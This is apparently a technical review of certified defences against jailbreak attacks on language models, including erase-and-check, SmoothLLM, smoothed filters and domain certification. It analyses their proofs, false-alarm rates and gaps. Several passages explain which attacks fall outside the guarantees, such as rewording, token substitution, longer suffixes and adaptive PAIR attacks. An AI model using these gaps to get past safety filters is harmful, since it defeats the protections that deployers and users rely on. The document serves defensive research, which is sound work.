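Erase-and-check gives the defender a much easier condition to satisfy than a majority vote would, because the filter has to flag only one of the checked texts rather than most of them. Kumar and colleagues compare it with a defense that runs the same checks on shortened prompts but takes a majority vote. With d = 20 there are 21 texts, so the filter has to flag at least 11. If the attacker adds l tokens, l of the 21 texts contain some part of the suffix, and in the worst case the filter labels all of those safe. The flags must then come from the remaining 21 − l texts, which are P and its shortened versions, so the vote can guarantee detection only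 when l is at most 10.

Even that is optimistic, because the filter would have to flag P with ten of its tokens missing. An average AdvBench prompt would have about six left, which is seldom enough to express a harmful request. Kumar and colleagues prove that, in general, such a vote could certify suffixes no longer than the smaller of d/2 and s − 1, where s is the number of texts the filter flags when nobody has attacked the prompt. They calculated this limit for 50 AdvBench prompts, and the share for which it reached any useful length was well below erase-and-check's certified accuracy.

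Their voting scheme is too simple to judge all smoothing by, but Delattre and colleagues find a similar weakness in votes over randomly masked copies. If the program masks each token with probability β, the guaranteed share of the vote after l added tokens is at most β^l. With 90% masking and 20 added tokens, that limit is about 12%, far short of a majority. They therefore handle suffixes by replacing tokens with random ones instead of masking them.

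Image classifiers involve the same trade-off. An attacker may cover part of a picture with a patch, and a defence can guarantee either the correct label or only that it will detect the attack. According to *PatchCensor* (2021), detection requires just one view of the image that the patch does not control. *PatchCleanser* (2021) compares the two guarantees on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, with a patch covering 2% of the pixels. Minority Reports, a defence that only detects attacks, reached a certified accuracy of 74.3%, against about 60% for PatchCleanser, which has to recover the label. However, Minority Reports was less accurate on unaltered images at that setting. When both defences had an accuracy of about 84% on unaltered images, both had a certified accuracy of about 60%. An attacker can also force Minority Reports to abstain on every image, much as someone can force erase-and-check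 to refuse a harmless prompt.

### The measured results

Kumar and colleagues built two filters. One was Llama 2, an open-weight chat model from Meta, instructed to answer "harmful" or "not harmful". It flagged 92% of the 520 AdvBench prompts. The other was DistilBERT, a smaller and faster version of BERT, which they trained and tuned on 400 of those prompts. It flagged all of the remaining 120.

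By the theorem, these are also the certified accuracies for all three perturbation sets and every value of d. Even with a perfect score on 120 prompts, the filter could still miss up to about one in 40, at 95% confidence. The training and test prompts came from the same collection, so the filter may do worse on requests in another style. In *JailbreakBench*, a public test of attacks and defences, Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024) point out that many collections of harmful prompts contain duplicates.

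Erase-and-check can't make up for a weak filter. *Adversarial Tokenization* (2025) tests two purpose-built filters on 100 unaltered harmful questions. Meta's Llama Guard gave the questions an average probability of 0.91 of being unsafe, and Google's ShieldGemma gave them 0.21. Inside erase-and-check, the filters would have certified accuracies of 91% and 21% on these questions, whatever the value of d.

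To measure false alarms, Kumar and colleagues had ChatGPT write 520 harmless prompts. In suffix mode with d = 20 and Llama 2 as the filter, the procedure passed more than 97% of them. With DistilBERT, it passed more than 98% of a test set of 120 prompts. Both results held for every erase length up to 30.

Both filters were prepared for half-finished sentences. Llama 2 was instructed to answer "not harmful" if a request was unclear, or too short and incomplete. DistilBERT's training data included shortened versions of harmless prompts, labeled "safe", but no shortened versions of harmful prompts, because a fragment of a harmful prompt may be harmless.

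The other two modes were much harder for Llama 2. Its accuracy on harmless prompts fell faster, and Kumar and colleagues tested no more than 12 tokens for insertion and three for infusion. DistilBERT handled insertions of up to 30 tokens in at most 0.3 seconds per prompt and classified 98.3% of the harmless prompts as harmless. But these prompts averaged only about 14 tokens and none exceeded 30, so raising the limit from 20 to 30 tokens added little to erase. The running time rose steeply in infusion mode.

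| Most scattered tokens erased | Harmless prompts passed | Seconds per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0.01 |
| 2 | 100% | 0.32 |
| 4 | 100% | 4.59 |
| 6 | 99.2% | 28.11 |

When the attacker may have scattered six tokens through the prompt, infusion mode needs 6,476 checks for a 14-token prompt and 768,212 for a 30-token prompt, about 120 times as many. This makes it impractical for prompts of ordinary length unless it only has to account for one or two added tokens.

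### Why the false alarm rate matters more than the certified accuracy

A filter that labels every text harmful has a certified accuracy of 100% against additions of any length, so certified accuracy means little without the share of harmless prompts that the filter lets through.

Each extra check adds another chance of a false alarm. Suppose a filter wrongly flags one harmless text in 200, and its mistakes are independent. The chance of at least one false alarm in 21 checks is then 1 − 0.995^21, or about 10%. With the 4,526 checks needed for three scattered tokens in a 30-token prompt, a false alarm is practically certain. Keeping the chance at 2% over that many checks would require a filter that wrongly flags fewer than five harmless texts in a million. Llama Guard's average on the 100 harmless questions in *Adversarial Tokenization* was 0.02. If that is treated as its false-alarm rate and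 mistakes are again independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 21 checks would be 35%.

The filter's mistakes are not independent, because neighbouring remainders differ by a single token and a filter that passes one usually passes the next. A question about photosynthesis, for example, is still about photosynthesis after losing its last few words. Without any assumption about dependence, the overall error rate can only be bounded between the highest rate of any single check and the sum of the rates of all the checks. For 21 checks at 0.5% each, that is between 0.5% and 10.5%.

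DistilBERT's results are near the favourable end of the range. Checking for up to four added tokens scattered through a 14-token prompt takes about 1,500 checks, yet DistilBERT flagged none of the 120 harmless prompts as harmful.

But even with a perfect filter, erase-and-check would raise false alarms on some harmless questions. Without its last four words, "How do I break into a car that belongs to me?" becomes "How do I break into a car", which a good filter might well flag. In infusion mode, erasing one word turns "how not to poison a dog" into "how to poison a dog".

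No other procedure can avoid this false alarm and keep the guarantee. The question about one's own car is the shorter question plus an allowed suffix, so any defence guaranteed to flag the shorter question under every suffix of that length must flag the longer one too. Erase-and-check flags a prompt only if it could be a prompt the filter flags plus a permitted addition, so it has the fewest false alarms possible for a given filter and perturbation set. A defender who wants fewer has to change the filter or accept a smaller d.

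ChatGPT's harmless prompts were an easy test of this, since they asked about subjects such as solar energy and Halloween traditions. *SoK: Rethinking Jailbreaking in the Era of Agentic AI* (Mia, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used a harder one, the 250 harmless prompts of XSTest, which resemble harmful requests. With Llama-3.1-8B as the chat model, erase-and-check raised the refusal rate from 8.0% to 46.8%. With Qwen3.5-4B, a newer and smaller model from Alibaba, the rate rose only from 2.4% to 2.8%.

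A gap that wide suggests that the two set-ups used filters of very different quality, perhaps with each chat model judging its own prompts. This is a guess, because the description of the experiment gives neither the filter nor the erase length. Response times rose by 41% with Llama and 19% with Qwen. The Llama figure probably understates the time the filter adds, because a refusal takes less time to write than an answer.

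In 2024, Chao and colleagues found no substantial rise in refusals, using Llama Guard as the filter and d = 20. They tested 100 harmless requests on the same topics as their harmful ones. One of their two chat models refused more than 60% of these without any defence, which left little room for a rise. The other refused 9%, so its result is more informative.

Even a 3% false alarm rate is high for a public service, where nearly all prompts are harmless. If one prompt in 1,000 is harmful and the filter catches 92% of harmful prompts, the service will refuse more than 30 harmless prompts for every harmful one it catches.

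### Prompts outside the perturbation set

The proof needs P itself to appear, word for word, among the remainders. Several kinds of prompt fail this by definition:

- Rewordings. If the attacker paraphrases the request, translates it or presents it as part of a story, no amount of erasing brings back a text that the filter has flagged.
- Substitutions. Replacing a single word of P is enough, because erasing the new word does not restore the old one.
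- Longer or differently placed additions. With d = 20, a suffix of 21 tokens always leaves at least one behind. Suffix mode also gives no protection against text in front of the request, and insertion mode gives none against two separate blocks.
- Requests that the filter misses. For the 8% of AdvBench prompts that Llama 2 passed in unaltered form, the theorem promises nothing.

Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) argue in *Breaking the Assumptions* that when a prompt gives the model a persona, the harm lies in the meaning of the whole text, so there is no separate harmful block to erase. A later section gives the success rates of such prompts.

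The proof could be extended to a limited form of substitution. Suppose the filter flags P and every version of P with one token missing. If an attacker replaces one token, infusion mode erases the replacement and leaves one of those versions, which the filter flags. The certified accuracy would then be the share of harmful prompts for which the filter flags all the shortened versions, not the filter's ordinary accuracy. Kumar and colleagues leave changes to the harmful prompt itself as future work.

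In *JailbreakBench*, Chao and colleagues replayed GCG prompts that had worked on the chat model Vicuna, this time with erase-and-check in place. The prompts still succeeded for 17% of the harmful requests, probably because Llama Guard failed to flag those requests even without the suffixes. That must be the reason if the suffixes were no longer than the 20 tokens that the procedure erased.

The procedure also has to receive the text it is meant to check. Mia and colleagues point out that a check on the user's message misses anything that enters later, such as a web page an AI agent retrieves or the output of a tool it uses.

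### Faster versions without a proof

Kumar and colleagues also designed three shortcuts and tested them on GCG suffixes of up to 20 tokens, with DistilBERT as the filter:

- RandEC checks a random sample of the remainders. With 30% of them it detected more than 90% of the attacked prompts in under 0.03 seconds each.
- GreedyEC erases whichever token's removal most raises the filter's "harmful" score, then repeats. Nine rounds detected more than 94% in under 0.06 seconds, and it flagged fewer than 4% of harmless prompts.
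- GradEC gives each token a weight between 0 and 1 and uses the filter's gradients to look for weights that make the text appear harmful. After 100 steps it detected 76% of prompts with the longest suffixes, in under 0.4 seconds.

None of them has a certificate, because none is guaranteed to check P. RandEC at 30% includes P in its sample only 30% of the time, so the proof supports a detection rate of about 30%. It detects more than that in practice because the filter also flags some of the neighbouring remainders, but an attacker might learn to prevent this. GreedyEC can erase a word of the request early on, after which it can never reach P. GradEC can stop searching before it finds the right tokens to erase.

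Kumar and colleagues also optimised the suffixes in these tests against the bare filter rather than the shortcuts, so the detection rates are probably higher than they would be against an attacker who knew which shortcut was in use. This objection doesn't apply to the full procedure, whose guarantee covers attackers who know everything about it.

The successors from 2025 and 2026 either give no proof or prove something else. *Explain-Delete-Defend* (Djema, Fouchal and Flauzac, 2025) tries to find the added tokens with SHAP, which estimates how much each token contributed to a model's output. It deletes the tokens that contributed most to the filter's "safe" answer, then runs the filter once more. With the same DistilBERT filter, it detected about 75% of harmful prompts with 20-token suffixes, but only after deleting 55% of the text. When it deleted 15% to 25%, it detected fewer than 40% of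 those with suffixes of eight or more tokens.

That is worse than RandEC, and the method saves less computation than it appears to. Djema and colleagues count two runs of the filter per prompt, but estimating SHAP scores by sampling, as they describe, also requires running the filter on many partial prompts. A second version uses no filter. It deletes the 20% of tokens that most influenced Vicuna's answer and has Vicuna answer again, which cut harmful answers from 100% to about 5%.

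*Adversarial Suffix Filtering* (2025) describes a separate program that looks for an adversarial suffix and either removes it or warns about it before the prompt reaches the chat model. This adds no computation to the chat model, but the program is not guaranteed to find the suffix. The paper criticises erase-and-check because the computation it requires grows exponentially. That criticism is fair for infusion mode when the erase length grows with the prompt, but suffix mode needs only one more check for each extra token it covers.

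Two projects from 2026 offer different kinds of formal guarantee. Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, hide random parts of the user's text while keeping the fixed part of the prompt intact, and certify the result against a number of changed tokens. This covers substitutions, which erase-and-check does not, but it again relies on counting votes. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) verifies regions of a filter's internal representations rather than prompts. In every filter tested, it found regions where harmful content provably passes.

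## Smoothed safety filters and chat models

Erase-and-check gives no guarantee once an attacker changes a word inside the request. Taking a majority vote over the outputs for randomly altered copies of the request can cover such changes, and since 2023 several groups have applied this method to safety filters or whole chat models. Their formulas look alike, but some guarantees cover every attack within a stated limit, while others hold only if attacks behave in an assumed way.

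### Answering several noisy copies

Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023) found that randomly changing a tenth of the characters in a gibberish suffix produced by GCG usually stopped it from working. Their defence, *SmoothLLM*, therefore makes N copies of the prompt, replaces a share q of the characters in each with random ones, and has the chat model answer every copy. A judge program marks each answer as harmful or not. If more than half are harmful, the system returns one of the harmful answers, and otherwise it returns one of the others. The noise covers the whole prompt because the defender doesn't know where a suffix begins, or whether there is one.

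GCG suffixes worked on 98% of harmful requests to Vicuna and about half of those to Llama 2. With more than six copies and enough random replacement, both rates fell below 1%. Two copies with 10% random replacement cut the rate to 13.9% on Vicuna and 3.1% on Llama 2. The defence was less consistent against PAIR, in which one language model keeps rewording a request until the target complies. PAIR's success rate fell by half on Vicuna and GPT-4, and by a factor of 29 on GPT-3.5.

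The noise also makes ordinary questions harder for the model to answer. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical knowledge, 5% noise and 20 copies lowered Vicuna's accuracy from 77.4% to 71.9%. To avoid this loss, Robey and colleagues suggest answering the original prompt whenever the vote finds no jailbreak. As printed, that rule would undo the defence. When noise disrupts an attack prompt, the noisy copies get harmless answers, so the vote finds no jailbreak and the system answers the original attack. They report about the same robustness as before, so their code presumably doesn't follow the rule as printed.

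### From one copy to a vote

Let α be the probability that the attack fails on one noisy copy. The copies are independent, so the number of failures among N copies follows a binomial distribution. The defence holds if the attack fails on at least half of them:

chance that the defence holds = sum over t from ⌈N/2⌉ to N of C(N,t) × α^t × (1 − α)^(N−t).

With ten copies, an α of 0.7 gives 95.3%. The vote magnifies the tendency of the single copies, so an α of 0.3 gives only 15%, and more copies would lower that further.

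This much is ordinary probability, and the difficulty is in finding α. Robey and colleagues assume that the suffix is *k-unstable*, meaning that the attack fails if at least k characters of the suffix have changed, and succeeds otherwise. Then α is the chance that the noise changes at least k characters of the suffix. For a prompt of m characters with a suffix of m_S characters and M random replacements, that is

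α = sum over i ≥ k of C(m_S,i) × C(m − m_S, M − i) / C(m,M),

if we ignore the small chance that a random replacement is the same as the original character.

The published formula has C(M,i) where it should have C(m_S,i). With the paper's average lengths for Llama 2 (168 characters, 95 of them in the suffix) and 16 replacements, the printed terms add up to about 0.00002 over all i instead of 1. The plotted guarantees are high, so this is probably a misprint and not the formula used for the plots.

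### An assumption about the attack

The masking certificates described earlier start with the winning label's measured share of votes on the received text and bound how far any attacker could shift it. The SmoothLLM formula uses no such measurement. Its inputs are the two lengths, the noise level, the number of copies and k, so it gives the same answer for every prompt with the same lengths and k. The defender does not know k or the length of the suffix when a prompt arrives.

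Nobody derives k from the model either. Robey and colleagues call k-instability a simplifying assumption and support it with their measurements on GCG suffixes. Their proof shows that a k-unstable attack will probably fail, but it doesn't rule out that an attacker could find one that isn't k-unstable.

Taken literally, the assumption is also very hard to satisfy. It requires the attack to fail for every string that differs from the suffix in k or more places. If two working suffixes of the same length differ in at least k characters, neither is k-unstable. The defence needs only the much weaker condition that *random* changes usually break the attack.

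### Testing the assumption

Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, measured how often attacks survive random character changes. They ran GCG and PAIR on 500 harmful requests against the 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Vicuna, and changed more and more characters. If the attacks were k-unstable, the success rate would drop to zero at some number of changes. Instead it fell roughly exponentially and levelled off above zero.

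For GCG on Llama 2 with scattered replacements, they fitted the curve

success rate after k changes = 0.292 × e^(−0.376k) + 0.013.

This gives 4.4% after six changes and 2.0% after ten, and it never drops below 1.3%. An exponential decline makes sense if an attack depends on a few critical characters and each random change has the same chance of hitting one. Every further change then removes the same fraction of the remaining attacks, here about 31%.

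When the noise overwrote one unbroken stretch of characters, the success rate was still 9.7% after ten changes and levelled off at 4.3%. PAIR prompts generally withstood the noise better than GCG suffixes because they rely on the meaning of the text, which a reader can understand despite several typos.

These fits are rough. The two Llama 2 curves should agree when there is no noise, but they give success rates of 31% and 21%. Some of the remaining successes may also be judging errors. Robey and colleagues found that heavy noise often led the model to reply that the question was a series of unrelated words, and that several common judges classify this reply as a jailbreak.

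### A weaker assumption, with numbers

Kumarappan and Mehrotra replace k-instability with *(k, ε)-instability*, under which an attack succeeds with probability at most ε if at least k characters of its suffix have changed. Setting ε to zero recovers k-instability. The new lower bound on α is the old α multiplied by 1 − ε.

Their example is a company that wants to stop at least 95% of GCG attacks on Llama 2 and accepts ε = 0.05. The fitted curve falls below 5% at 5.49 changes, so k is 6. The prompt has 240 characters, of which the suffix makes up 100, and the noise replaces 24. The calculation then runs as follows:

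- On average, 10 of the 24 replacements are in the suffix. The chance of at least six there is 97.8%.
- The attack therefore fails on one copy with probability at least 0.95 × 0.978 = 0.929.
- With N = 10, the attack fails on at least five copies with probability 99.998%, so it gets through about once in 48,000 attempts.

Under strict k-instability, that last figure would be below one in 20 million. The company also needs far fewer than ten copies, since the same formula gives 99.5% for two.

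The 99.998% depends on how the remaining 5% of successes are distributed across suffixes. The definition of (k, ε)-instability applies to a single suffix, but the value of ε comes from an average over many. If every suffix survives the noise 5% of the time, the vote almost always stops the attack. If 95% of suffixes always break and the other 5% never do, the average is the same, but the vote never stops that 5% because the attack succeeds on every copy. The defence then holds for about 95% of attacks, however many copies it uses. A success rate averaged over prompts cannot distinguish these cases. Distinguishing them would require testing many noisy copies of each prompt and reporting the results prompt by prompt.

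### Why a fitted bound is a forecast

Even with good estimates for every suffix, the result would apply only to attacks like those in the sample. Kumarappan and Mehrotra acknowledge that the fitted numbers are specific to one model and one attack, and that a company would have to refit them for its own case. They also assume that the attacker does not adapt to the defence. Such a bound can be useful for planning, but it does not cover an attacker who looks for strings that survive noise.

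There is some evidence on attackers who adapt to the defence. Robey and colleagues optimised suffixes against a simplified version of their defence, SmoothLLM, and found them no stronger than ordinary ones. Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing*, ran PAIR directly against the defended model. This raised PAIR's success rate against SmoothLLM from 52% to 60% on Vicuna and from 34% to 40% on GPT-3.5.

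Their own defence adds a repair step. It damages each copy at random and then corrects the spelling, paraphrases or summarises it before the chat model answers. The repairs come from *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024), which votes over rewordings that keep the meaning. The promised guarantee is a theorem for any defence of this type. With probability at least 1 − ε, where ε is now the permitted chance of failure, the vote refuses the request if

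α ≥ 1/2 + √(ln(1/ε) / 2N).

For ten copies and ε = 0.05, α must be at least 0.887. Lin and colleagues call the bound tight, but the exact binomial formula above requires only about 0.70. More importantly, the theorem takes α as given. To connect α to the noise level q, they assume that the refusal rate rises at least in proportion to q. They call the slope a Lipschitz constant, but a Lipschitz constant only bounds the rate of change from above.

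In experiments, the best version of this defence let through 38% of attacks by AutoDAN-Turbo, a program that combines jailbreak strategies, on both Vicuna and Qwen2.5, and 31% on GPT-3.5. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because α was evidently too low for those prompts. The defence has a practical advantage over SmoothLLM, because it impairs instruction-following less. On a test of following precise instructions, Vicuna scored 38.1% without a defence, 36.7% with the repair step and 19.8% with SmoothLLM.

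### The filter as a knapsack problem

Chen and colleagues assume only that an attacker can substitute at most d tokens. They measure how often a safety filter flags noisy copies of a single prompt, then ask how low that share could fall under such an attack. They could not determine this from their attack experiments, because random noise makes bad inputs harder to find.

The filter's behaviour on each possible noisy copy is unknown, so the proof has to allow for the worst filter that fits the measurement. Finding that filter is a version of the knapsack problem, the puzzle of choosing items under a weight limit. Each copy is an item. Its weight is the probability that the noise produces it from the prompt x, and its value is the same probability for the altered prompt x′. The worst filter flags copies whose total weight equals the measured share and whose total value is as small as possible.

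Take three items and a filter that flags 70% of the copies of x.

| Noisy copy | Probability from x | Probability from x′ | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.6 | 3 |

In the fractional version, the filter may give any score between 0 and 1, so it can flag part of an item. The choice with the lowest total value starts with the item that has the lowest ratio of value to weight. It takes all of A, which supplies 0.5 of the weight at a value of 0.1, and two thirds of B, which supplies the remaining 0.2 at a value of 0.2. The total value is 0.3, so any filter that fits the measurement flags at least 30% of the copies of x′.

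In the 0-1 version, the filter must answer yes or no, so it has to flag whole items. A alone is too light. A and B together weigh 0.8 and have a value of 0.4, the lowest of any combination that is heavy enough, so the guaranteed share is 40%. If the system treats a prompt as harmful when at least 35% of its copies are flagged, only the 0-1 version certifies this case.

Real prompts have too many possible copies to list, so Chen and colleagues group all copies with the same ratio. When the noise masks tokens, there are only two groups, and the result is the masking bound from earlier in the report. When the noise replaces tokens with random ones, the number of groups depends on d but not on the length of the prompt. The exact 0-1 calculation can still take exponential time, so all the radii they report come from the fractional version. If the filter may return any score between 0 and 1, no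 method can prove a better bound from the measured share alone.

Random replacement can turn any text into any other text of the same length. A filter that flagged every possible noisy copy of x would therefore also flag every noisy copy of every other prompt of that length, and the radius would be unlimited. But no finite sample can establish that a filter flags every copy, and with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens the two kinds of noise give nearly the same bounds.

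### What the radii of 2.02 and 6.41 mean

The tests used 50 AdvBench prompts, with a million noisy copies of each and 99% confidence per prompt. In the main test, the noise altered each token with probability 0.1, and the attacker could substitute tokens anywhere. The table shows average certified radii, measured in tokens for the first two kinds of noise and in characters for the third, which SmoothLLM uses.

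| Filter built on | Replaced tokens | Masked tokens | Replaced characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 1.02 | 1.00 | 2.25 |
| Llama-2-7B | 1.86 | 1.92 | 3.24 |
| Llama-3-8B | 1.54 | 1.82 | 3.16 |
| GPT-4o | 2.02 | 2.00 | 3.84 |
| Estimated limit set by meaning | 2.12 | 2.12 | 4.04 |

The last column shows that SmoothLLM's noise can support a certificate without assuming k-instability, at least when applied to a filter. But the certificate covers only about four changed characters, far fewer than a GCG suffix contains.

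For the bottom row, Chen and colleagues counted the fewest tokens that would have to be removed from each prompt to leave no harmful request, and subtracted one. A filter that always agreed with their judgement could not have a larger radius. The certificate for GPT-4o nearly reaches that limit on these short prompts but falls well below it on longer ones. When they repeated each request five times, the estimated limit rose to 14.6 tokens, but the radius for Llama-3-8B rose only to 6.62, even with heavier noise.

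These radii depend on a very low threshold. The system treats a prompt as harmful if the filter flags more than 0.0046% of its copies, or about one in 22,000. Like erase-and-check, it therefore guarantees only the label "harmful", and the filter must very rarely flag noisy copies of harmless prompts. The researchers chose the threshold using harmless prompts from another test set, but they did not measure the false alarm rate on fresh ones. When they recalculated six representative cases with thresholds of 10% and 50%, the average radius fell to zero.

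Under the masking bound with a masking probability of 0.1, the guaranteed share is at most 10% after one change and 0.01% after four. A threshold of 0.0046%, or about one in 22,000, therefore allows at most four changes, and a majority vote allows none. The low threshold also makes the system slow, because the defender needs tens of thousands of noisy copies of every incoming prompt to tell whether a share is above or below the threshold.

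The figure of 6.41 comes from an easier setting, in which Chen and colleagues assumed that the attacker leaves the first ten tokens alone and added no noise there. They appended 20 repetitions of a padding string to the prompt and altered each token after the tenth with probability 0.25. An average AdvBench prompt has about 16 tokens, so more than half of the request stayed readable in every copy. In this setting, the Llama-3-8B filter could withstand an average of 6.41 token substitutions in the noisy part. The certificate doesn't cover insertions, so the filter is not guaranteed to withstand every six-token suffix.

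The radius grows with more noise. It is 11.47 at a probability of 0.5 and infinite at 1, where the noise erases everything after the tenth token. No suffix can then change the filter's output, but the filter also cannot check whether the rest of the request is harmless.

Chen and colleagues note that the mathematics used for filters could also apply to a chat model if a judge labelled its answers safe or unsafe, but they expect useful certificates to be hard to obtain for chat models.

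### Certified Semantic Smoothing

Cheng and colleagues report much larger radii for their defence, Certified Semantic Smoothing. It makes copies of the user's text, and in each copy it keeps a random k of the n tokens and hides the rest by blocking attention to them. A version of Llama-3-8B trained on such partial prompts decides whether to refuse each copy, and the defence follows the majority decision. When the defence keeps 70% of the tokens, they report an average certified radius of 14.6 tokens for prompts under GCG attack.

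Let P(Z=0) be the chance that a copy shows none of the r altered tokens. Their condition for a certificate is that the winner's lead over the runner-up satisfies

p_A − p_B > 1 − 2P(Z=0).

The masking argument gives a stricter condition than the theorem: the lead must exceed 2 − 2P(Z=0), which is twice the share of copies that show an altered token. The paper's proof reaches this condition in its last step, then wrongly states that it is the theorem's inequality. A later proposition also uses the stricter condition, but the algorithm that computes the radii uses the weaker one.

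A small example shows that the weaker, printed condition is wrong. Let n = 50, k = 25 and r = 1, so each token is visible in exactly half of the copies and P(Z=0) = 0.5. The printed condition then requires only a lead above zero. Suppose the model refuses every copy in which the word "poison" is visible and a tenth of the copies in which it is hidden. It refuses 50% + 5% = 55% of the copies, a lead of 10 points, so the printed condition certifies the refusal against any single edit. But if an attacker replaces "poison" with a word that doesn't trigger a refusal, the model refuses only 5% of the copies and the system complies. The correct condition requires a lead of more than 100 points, which is impossible, so it certifies nothing in this example.

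The table compares the paper's median radii with the largest radius that the masking argument allows for a unanimous vote, a limit that is the same for prompts of any length. MMLU is a set of exam questions with four answer choices each, so guessing scores 25%.

| Tokens kept | Reported median radius | Highest possible radius | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28 | 6 | 34.2% |
| 20% | 24 | 3 | 48.6% |
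| 30% | 21 | 1 | 56.1% |
| 50% | 15 | 0 | 65.8% |
| 70% | 8 | 0 | 67.9% |
| 90% | 1 | 0 | 68.3% |

The 70% setting that Cheng and colleagues recommend therefore has no certificate. A radius above one token requires hiding more than two thirds of the user's text, and the model then answers far fewer questions correctly.

The wrong condition does not explain all the reported figures. With the paper's settings of 100,000 copies and an error rate of 0.001, and with 70% of the tokens kept, even the wrong condition could certify at most seven altered tokens, yet the paper reports a median of 8 in one experiment and an average of 14.6 in another. The text is also inconsistent with the tables. It gives SmoothLLM a certified accuracy of 4.2% and a radius of 2.10, but in the table 4.2 is the radius and 2.10 is the running time in seconds. For the 70% setting, accuracy on harmless questions is 94.1%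 in one table and 67.9% in another, although the paper defines both as MMLU scores.

Even with the right condition, the certificate would cover only substitutions. Cheng and colleagues say that it also covers insertions and deletions, but their proof compares the two prompts position by position, so both must have the same length. GCG adds tokens, so a radius computed on an attacked prompt does not apply to the shorter request the attacker started from.

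The measured results do not depend on the proof. GCG succeeded on 84.2% of requests to the undefended model and 1.2% of requests with the defence at 70%. This suggests that training on partial prompts helps against known attacks.

The printed condition is also correct for a different system. With two labels, it is equivalent to p_A > 1 − P(Z=0), which guarantees that the winning label keeps at least some of its votes after the attack. That is not enough for a majority vote, but it would be enough for a filter that treats a prompt as harmful whenever any possible copy is flagged. This is close to the rule behind the radii of Chen and colleagues. To pass a harmless prompt, such a filter would have to flag none of its partial copies, and Cheng and colleagues did not test their filter that way.

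## Guarantees about generated text

Every certificate so far has protected a single decision, such as a news topic or the label "harmful". Even SmoothLLM, which returns full answers, first has a judge program label each one harmful or harmless. The text itself is harder to certify because there are so many possible answers, about 10^470 of them for a 100-token answer with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens.

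Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, point out that a language model generates each token from the ones before it, so changing one token changes the input for every later one. A proof that the fifth token stays the same is no use if an attacker can change the second. "The same answer" is also hard to define. A cleaning tip that begins "To sanitize" may be as good as one that begins "You should", but a laboratory instruction to add 2.2 grams differs from one to add 2.3. Researchers have therefore proved narrower statements than "the answer stays the same".

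### A limit that holds for every prompt

Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs*, wanted to keep a chatbot on its subject. A health service's chatbot, for example, should not explain how to commit tax fraud, whatever a user adds to the request. Their guarantee, domain certification, limits the probability of each unwanted answer y:

for all prompts x, M(y|x) ≤ ε,

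where M(y|x) is the chance that the system returns exactly y when it receives x. There is no original prompt here and no limit on the number of edits, because the statement covers every possible prompt.

The method, VALID, combines a large general model L with a guide G, a small language model trained only on text about the permitted subject. The guide scores an answer without reading the prompt. To answer a prompt x, the system does the following:

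1. L writes an answer y, which has N tokens.
2. The program computes L(y|x), the chance that L writes exactly this answer to x, and G(y), the chance that the guide writes it.
3. If L(y|x) ≤ 2^(kN) × G(y), the system returns y. The setting k controls how much likelier each token may be, on average, under L than under the guide.
4. Otherwise the system discards y and tries again. After T failed attempts it declines to answer.

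The proof takes two lines. If y fails the test for a prompt, the system never returns it. If y passes, then L writes it with probability at most 2^(kN) × G(y) on each attempt, and there are at most T attempts, so

M(y|x) ≤ T × 2^(kN) × G(y).

The prompt does not appear on the right-hand side, so the limit is the same for all prompts.

Suppose answers are 20 tokens long, k = 4 and T = 4, and the guide gives each token a probability of 2^−3 in an on-subject answer and 2^−10 in an off-subject answer.

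| | On subject | Off subject |
|---|---|---|
| Guide's probability for the answer, G(y) | 2^−60 | 2^−200 |
| Highest L(y\|x) that passes the test | no limit (2^20) | 2^−120 |
| Limit on M(y\|x) | no limit (2^22) | 2^−118 |

The limit for the off-subject answer is about 3 × 10^−36. If a jailbreak makes L give each token of this answer a probability of one half, L(y|x) is 2^−20, far above 2^−120, and the system rejects the answer. A prompt that makes the answer very likely therefore fails, and an attacker has to look for a prompt that keeps the answer improbable enough to pass.

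### What the limit costs

Emde and colleagues tested three subjects.

| Permitted subject | Large model | Guide's parameters | Off-subject texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shakespeare's plays | Gemma 2 2B | 34 million | film reviews, the Bible and others |
| Computer science news | Gemma 2 2B | 109 million | other news topics, plus the texts above |
| Medical questions | Llama 3 8B | 184 million | answers about general knowledge |

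The researchers set k so that the test wrongly rejected 10% of on-subject texts. In all three cases, 95% of the off-subject texts had a limit below 10^−10. Short answers get weaker limits because G(y) shrinks with every extra token. For the medical system, the researchers focused on answers of at least ten tokens.

A single limit for the whole test set must hold even in the worst case. To guarantee a limit of 10^−5 for every off-subject answer in the medical test, the system had to reject 15% of on-subject answers. Allowing five attempts instead of one roughly halved the false rejections at most settings and raised the limit only fivefold.

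Llama 3 alone scored 73.4% on PubMedQA, a set of questions about medical research. Emde and colleagues also measured a stricter score, which counted a question as correct only if Llama chose the right option and the system accepted the full reference answer. This lowered the score to 66.7% with a limit of 10^−5 and 47.7% with a limit of 10^−10.

The guide is too weak to replace the large model. On an artificial sorting task, a model of the guide's size produced valid output 60% to 67% of the time, compared with 91% to 93% for the larger one.

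### Adding up the bad answers

Limiting the probability of each bad answer does little to limit the chance of getting any bad answer. If a text has 34 places where either of two words would do, it has about 17 billion versions. A limit of 10^−10 on the probability of each version doesn't limit their total probability, because the individual limits add up to more than 1.

Emde and colleagues acknowledge that a deployer would want the total, but consider it intractable because the number of bad answers grows exponentially with length and nobody can describe the set precisely. They instead use the largest limit over a finite test set. Their deployment example shows how easy it is to confuse this maximum with the total. For a service that handles ten requests a second and can tolerate one off-subject answer from the test set per year, they recommend a limit of about 10^−9. But if the test set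 contains 10,000 answers, that limit would allow up to about 3,000 off-subject answers from it a year.

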